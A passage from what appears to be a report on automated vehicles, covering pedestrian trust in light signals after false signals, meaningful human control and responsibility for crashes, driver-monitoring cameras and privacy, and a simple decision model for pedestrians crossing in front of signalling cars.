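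The car had a light strip that pulsed to signal that the car would yield. For half of the participants, the strip lit up a second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, a second after. The car sometimes stopped or drove past without the light, but it always stopped when the strip lit up. By the end of the 36th trial, each participant had seen the strip light up and the car stop 19 times, counting once in practice.

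In the 37th trial, the strip lit up when the car was 38 metres and 2.8 seconds away from the pedestrian, but the car didn't brake. About 30 percent of participants walked in front of the car.

About the same share of both groups walked in front of the car when it lit up at full speed. Kaleefathullah had expected people used to the late signal to do better, because they had only seen the light come on when the car was already slowing, so a light at full speed should have seemed odd to them. Waiting until the car brakes to switch on the signal may therefore not protect people who have come to rely on the light. But with about 30 people in each group, the comparison is imprecise, and the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

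Other features of the experiment make the 30 percent hard to apply to real streets:

- Nobody could get hurt, so participants may have taken more risks than they would in front of a real car.
- Some people also walked in front of the car when it drove past without a light, so the false signal may not account for every collision.
- The simulated car didn't react to the pedestrian, whereas a real one might brake hard for someone who steps out, provided it has detected her.
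- The participants saw 19 correct signals within an hour or so. Over years of correct signals, people might come to trust the light even more, or they might pay it less attention.

Trust fell sharply after the failure. Among participants used to the early signal, it stayed below its earlier level for the next 12 trials, and none of them walked in front of the car when the light failed a second time. The thesis cites a smaller virtual-reality study, with 18 participants, in which trust also dropped after an incorrect display but recovered very quickly. People can evidently learn caution from one failure in a simulator, but on a real road the first failure may injure them.

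A very reliable signal can still put people at risk if enough of them depend on it. Suppose, for illustration, that automated cars in a large city signal to pedestrians a million times a day, and that one signal in 100,000 is false. That makes ten false signals a day. If 30 percent of the people who see them step out, three people a day will walk in front of a car that isn't going to stop. Any one pedestrian would almost never see a false signal, so her own experience would give her no reason to doubt the next one.

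A signal can mislead even when it works properly, because the car's plan changes or the signal is meant for someone else (Section 8). An intention strip that pulsed only during firm braking would reduce the risk from changed plans, but it would lose most of the one second of time that the strip saved in Braunschweig. The Leeds experiment also gives little reason to expect that people would check for themselves whether the car is braking.

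Training has a similar drawback. It helps people understand a signal and act on it sooner, which also makes them more likely to act on a false one. Teaching people only what the signal means could therefore increase the danger. They would also need practice with a car that shows the signal but doesn't stop, to learn to look for braking before they step out. The Leeds results suggest that one such experience might be enough, at least briefly, but the experiment ended after the second failure, so it can't show whether the caution lasts.

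### Who took part

Children and older people, who most need help at a crossing, were largely absent from these studies. The Munich participants were between 19 and 30, and those in the Leeds simulator were between 18 and 36. No participant near Turin was older than 62, and none in Virginia was older than 65. The Braunschweig participants had an average age of 34. Bazilinskyy and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 from their surveys.

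Age could change the results in either direction. Lau and colleagues cite research showing that older pedestrians can misjudge how soon a car will arrive because their senses and thinking have declined. A clear light might help them more than it helps a student, who can judge the braking for herself. But if they find it harder to judge the car's movement, they would also find it harder to notice a false signal. Children could have the same problem, and they may not understand that a light can be wrong, but results from adults can't show whether either is true.

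The experiments also selected people who could see the signals. Participants near Turin and in Virginia had normal or corrected eyesight, and the Braunschweig study excluded people with red-green colour blindness so that everyone could recognise the turquoise light. Only one Munich participant was colour-blind, too few to show how well colour-blind people can read the strips. Cataracts, a narrow field of vision or dazzling sunlight might make a thin band of light hard to find.

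None of the signals in these experiments made a sound. Participants in Braunschweig wore ear muffs because the noise of the electric van slowing down might have revealed that it was going to stop. A few people in Virginia said they had listened to the cars when deciding whether to cross. People who can't see the road depend on such sounds much more. Even if every car had the same strip and never signalled falsely, they would still need an approaching car to slow down audibly, signal its next move with a sound, or wait until they have crossed.

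## Who decides and who is responsible

All three measures give people new duties. Drivers have to respond to reminders and learn what their cars can't handle, and pedestrians have to interpret a vehicle's light signals. In return, they should be able to do something they couldn't do before, such as brake in time or cross a road safely. If a measure doesn't achieve this, it only adds a duty that people may be blamed for failing.

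### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is control good enough to make it fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does. The term comes from a debate about weapons. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, dates it to 2015, when scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control.

A project at Delft University of Technology then worked out what meaningful human control could mean for cars. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring together its results in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. They assume that people and institutions should ultimately control driving in mixed traffic and be morally responsible for it, even if they are far from the steering wheel. This requires an automated driving system to meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

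Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver in a hurry, who may have a reason to ignore a stop sign. A car that stops anyway goes against her reason but follows those of lawmakers and other road users. So somebody has to decide whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues think society can't settle this once and for all.

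Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that she may have to answer for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the 2018 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven on which the project built, explains that someone can be responsible for an outcome she couldn't control at the time if she was responsible at an earlier moment, as with a drunk driver. With an automated car, the earlier moment might be an engineer's decision, long before the crash, to leave out a function.

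Calvert and colleagues applied both conditions to three crashes, two involving Tesla's Autopilot and one involving the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They concluded that all three cars failed the tracking condition, because people had good reason to want them to brake and none braked suitably. Nobody met both parts of the tracing condition. The drivers could be expected to know that they might be held responsible, but they couldn't supervise the car as well as their role required. The manufacturers knew the limits of their systems, but many companies have used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame.

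A failure of tracking is easy to find after a crash, because the car has done something nobody wanted, but the tracking condition is more useful beforehand. Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, treats meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not as an end state. On this view, designers would ask before a car goes on sale whose reasons it will respond to and who could answer for it.

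### Scoring a driver who was watching

Suppose a driver is using a Level 2 system on a motorway at 120 km/h. She is holding the wheel and watching the road when she sees a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. Her car has always braked for queues in town, so she waits for it to brake. She doesn't know that the system doesn't respond to stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. If she needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², she needs 143 metres to stop, which leaves her 1.7 seconds to realise her mistake. She realises too late and hits the lorry.

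The Delft project has a table for assessing tracing in a case like this. The assessor scores each person involved from 0 to 5 on four aspects, then takes the highest score for each aspect. The final score is the lowest of these four, because a weakness in one aspect limits the others. The scores below are invented.

| Aspect | Driver | Engineers | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control of the car | 4 | 1 | 4 |
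| Involvement | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Ability to understand and use the system | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of their own moral responsibility | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The final score is 4 out of 5, although the driver has just hit a lorry. The engineers knew the limit and the driver knew she was responsible, so the rule combines their strengths as if they were one person. But tracing requires one person with both kinds of understanding. A stricter rule would take each person's lowest score and then choose the highest of these. The driver and the engineers each have a lowest score of 1, so the result would be 1. This rule better fits the crash analysis by Calvert and colleagues, who judged drivers and designers separately.

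The example published by Santoni de Sio and colleagues shows a similar weakness in understanding. Their car, which either a person or the automation could drive, scored 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but only 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2.

The stricter rule also shows what each measure for drivers can do. Monitoring could raise the driver's involvement, but she already scores 5 for that. Training could raise her understanding from 1 to 4, which would also raise her lowest score to 4. Monitoring would help more than training if a driver knew the limit but was reading a message. Training has to improve what drivers do at the wheel, however, because they can know a limit and still not recognise it on the road (Section 6). Engineers could also make the car brake for stationary vehicles, so that drivers wouldn't have to know about this limit.

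### When a warning moves the blame

The main objection to monitoring and training is that they protect manufacturers more than drivers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a driver who takes the blame for something she couldn't control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Monitoring and training can both put her in this position, because a record of alerts can show that the car warned her and a certificate can show that somebody told her about the limit. After a course, the driver who hit the lorry could no longer say that she had never heard of the limit, even if the course had covered it in a single slide.

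In a Delft focus group, 11 Dutch driving examiners shared some of this concern. They said that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure that buyers understood their cars' assistance functions. They also opposed making supervision of the automation a key part of driving, or of driver training, because supervising takes extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has. The opinions of 11 examiners can't establish what drivers are able to learn, but they fit the evidence that people supervise badly (Section 1).

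A driver who has been warned and trained can do more than one who hasn't. In the Southampton simulator, drivers who had read the manual were far more likely than untrained ones to leave the system off in glare (Section 6), so it seems fair to expect more of them. Training that doesn't improve drivers' decisions gives no reason to expect more of them, even if they hold a certificate.

The timing of warnings matters in the same way. If the car had warned the driver 5 seconds before it reached the lorry, she would have had 167 metres, enough to stop. With 2 seconds' warning she would have had 67 metres, and after reacting and braking she would still have hit the lorry at about 109 km/h. A record containing only "driver warned" would not distinguish the two cases. Investigators should therefore ask what the driver could still have done when the warning came.

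A court may also need to decide who pays, but that settles only part of the question. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility. In the lorry crash, they raise these questions:

- **Culpability:** who deserves blame?
- **Moral accountability:** can the driver understand and explain what her car did?
- **Public accountability:** can the officials who approved the car explain why they accepted the limit?
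- **Active responsibility:** were the people who had a duty to prevent the crash able to fulfil it?

Making the manufacturer liable, as happens from Level 3 upwards (Section 1), would ensure that somebody compensates the lorry driver, but it wouldn't by itself help the next driver understand her car. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) similarly distinguishes nominal liability from real responsibility. It reports on a workshop of 11 invited experts from research, industry and government, who agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control at Levels 2 and 3.

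The experts' proposals would spread the work. Drivers would have regular assessments that keep up with software updates, and authorities would certify the updates as well as the original car. Cars would also need more backups for when the driver fails. The experts were a small, invited group, so their agreement doesn't show that the proposals would work. But backups have a clear advantage over the other proposals because they help even when the driver does the wrong thing.

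Calvert and colleagues add that approval authorities may also have to answer for a car's behaviour, particularly in Europe, where they have an important legal role. If an authority knows that drivers can't supervise a system well and approves it anyway, a warning in the manual is a poor reason to put all the blame on the driver.

### Feeling in control

A display that explains what the car is doing might help a driver intervene in time, or it might only make her feel more in charge. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) reports two studies of this kind of transparency with drivers, a small design workshop and then an online study.

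Both studies asked people to imagine sitting in the driver's seat in two situations. On a busy motorway, another car cut in dangerously from the right. On an empty suburban street, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and a school later appeared from behind some trees. The workshop participants ended up with two display designs for these scenes. One was sparse and gave explicit messages only in emergencies, while the other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next.

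In the online study, 206 licensed drivers were randomly assigned to see one of the two displays. After each scene, they chose what they would do, from taking over to checking their phones. The researchers converted these choices into the highest automation level each person would accept, from 0 to 3. They also asked how much people trusted the car.

People who trusted the car more also accepted more automation. The correlation was 0.576, so trust accounted for about a third of the variation in the level they accepted. People who trusted the car on the motorway also tended to trust it in the suburb, but the automation level someone accepted in one situation didn't predict the level they would accept in the other (correlation −0.002). This is a reason to let drivers choose how much to delegate on each stretch of road, instead of setting one level for each person.

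One of the 14 people who wrote comments trusted the car and felt safe, but still preferred to take over and handle the situation personally. A better display might not change that preference, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

Tanevska and colleagues wanted to find out how transparency interacts with the sense of agency, but their preliminary results include no measure of that sense. They conclude that the amount of information on the display influenced trust, but they give no figures comparing the two displays. Participants answered questions about computer-generated pictures and did not drive, so the study recorded only their intentions.

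Experiments with external signals measured how much in control pedestrians felt. A pulsing strip raised this feeling, although the van stopped the same way without it (Section 9), and an arrow that people liked lowered it (Section 8). So researchers can't judge a display by how much in control people feel. They could instead have a simulated car make a mistake and compare how early drivers with each display intervene. If the fuller display made drivers feel more in control but no quicker to notice the mistake, it would be making them overconfident.

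### The camera in the cabin

Driver monitoring also requires drivers to accept a camera pointed at their faces. At Level 2 or 3, a driver who objects can leave the automation off, but she can't avoid the distraction warning that every new car in the EU must now have (Section 2).

The European Commission set limits on what the distraction warning system may do with its data. The system may use camera images but may not identify the driver from them. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, and must process them in a closed loop. EU law also forbids giving third parties access to the data and requires that they be deleted immediately after processing. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the system constantly overwrites its images and doesn't automatically record sound.

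The driver can switch the system off, but only until she next starts the car (Section 2). The manufacturer decides whether this turns off the whole system or only its warnings. In some cars she may therefore be able to silence the warnings while the camera keeps measuring where she looks. If she tapes over the lens, the car has to show a constant failure warning.

Critics doubt that the data will stay in the car. In FleetPoint's *Your new car is legally required to spy on you*, Miguel Fornés of the privacy company Incogni argues that a faulty software update or a hacker could turn the camera into a live feed. He cites a weakness discovered in 2022 that let strangers unlock, start and locate certain Honda, Nissan, Infiniti and Acura cars with only the vehicle identification number. He also fears that insurers and investigators will want footage after a collision, and says American prosecutors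 have already used data from Tesla's cabin cameras to show that drivers weren't paying attention.

Incogni benefits from concern about privacy, and some of these points are stronger than others. Fornés complains that the law doesn't define the storage period, but the duty to delete data immediately after processing does limit it. The weakness found in 2022 shows that a connected car can have serious security flaws, though it didn't involve cabin cameras. Deleting old images protects a driver from someone looking for records of past journeys, but not from someone watching live.

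A more serious problem is that the ban on identifying drivers applies to the distraction warning and not to the camera, so a manufacturer could use the same camera for another function, such as recognising the driver to adjust her seat. General EU data-protection law would still apply, but much of it depends on consent, and Fornés argues that drivers have little real choice about accepting a car's terms.

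Deleting monitoring data protects the driver's privacy but makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a crash. Somebody has to find out whether the car warned the driver and how much time she had to react, and without data neither she nor the manufacturer can prove when the warning came. Instead of pictures of her face, the car could store the time of each alert and whether it rated her as attentive, keep these records only after a crash, and give her the same access to them as the manufacturer. Such records would have been enough to show that the monitor in the San Antonio crash had rated the driver as attentive (Section 5).

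A distracted driver can kill other people, so her privacy isn't the only interest at stake. That danger justifies a compulsory warning more easily than a record of where she looked on every trip, because the warning can prevent a crash, while the record mostly helps people who want to judge her later.

### The pedestrian's choice

Pedestrians don't buy the car or take a course, but they too have to decide how far to rely on it. A simple game shows how a signal affects this decision. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing before the car, loses 100 if it hits her, and gets 0 if she waits. If *p* is the chance that the car fails to yield and hits her, crossing is worth on average

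(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the car detects 98 percent of pedestrians and always yields to them, but hits any undetected pedestrian who steps out. Its perception strip lights up for 95 percent of the people it has detected. People it hasn't detected also see a light 1 percent of the time. The first three rows of the table follow from these figures by Bayes' rule (Section 2). Each of the last two rows changes one assumption.

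| What the pedestrian sees | Chance that the car fails to yield | Average value of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car without a strip | 2% | −1.0 | Wait |
| A lit strip | 0.02% | +0.98 | Cross |
| A dark strip | 29% | −28 | Wait |
| A lit strip, if half of undetected people see a light meant for somebody else | 1.1% | −0.07 | Wait |
| A lit strip, if the car goes first in 3% of cases after detecting someone | 3% | −2.1 | Wait |

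In the first three cases, the strip informs her. She should always wait without it, but with it she can cross when it lights up, and when it stays dark she has a much stronger reason to wait than before.

In the last two cases, the same light can mislead her. It may be meant for the person beside her, or the car may have detected her and still plan to go first (Section 8). The strip looks the same in all three cases in which it is lit, so she may cross believing the risk is 0.02 percent when it is 50 or 150 times higher. It would be unfair to blame her, because her decision was reasonable given what she could see. Responsibility should lie with the people who chose the signal and decided where cars would use it.

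The result also depends on the loss assigned to being hit. A loss of 100 is far too low for a death if crossing first saves only a few seconds. With a loss of 10,000, crossing is worthwhile only if the risk of being hit is below 0.01 percent, and even the correctly lit strip is no longer enough to justify it. She should then wait until she can also see the car braking.

A reliable signal could also lead pedestrians to exploit the car (Section 1). If they know from a lit strip that the car will stop, they can go first every time, even where the car has priority. Pedestrians can't be sure that a human driver will stop, and this uncertainty helps drivers get their turn. On a street where somebody steps out every 100 metres, a car travelling at 30 km/h takes 12 seconds between stops. If each stop adds 8 seconds, the car's average speed falls to 18 km/h.

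An automated car can't use the threat of a collision to deter people from stepping in front of it. It could light the strip only at marked crossings, or only when it is going to yield, but pedestrians elsewhere would then lose a useful warning, because an unlit strip would no longer mean that the car hasn't detected them. A city could also fine people who step out where they shouldn't, or accept slower cars in return for streets that are easier to cross.

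In the Delft project's terms, this is a question of tracking, because the passengers have a reason to keep moving and the pedestrian has a reason to cross. A city council would have to answer to both. If it leaves the decision to manufacturers, the passengers will probably have more influence, because they or the taxi company buy the car.
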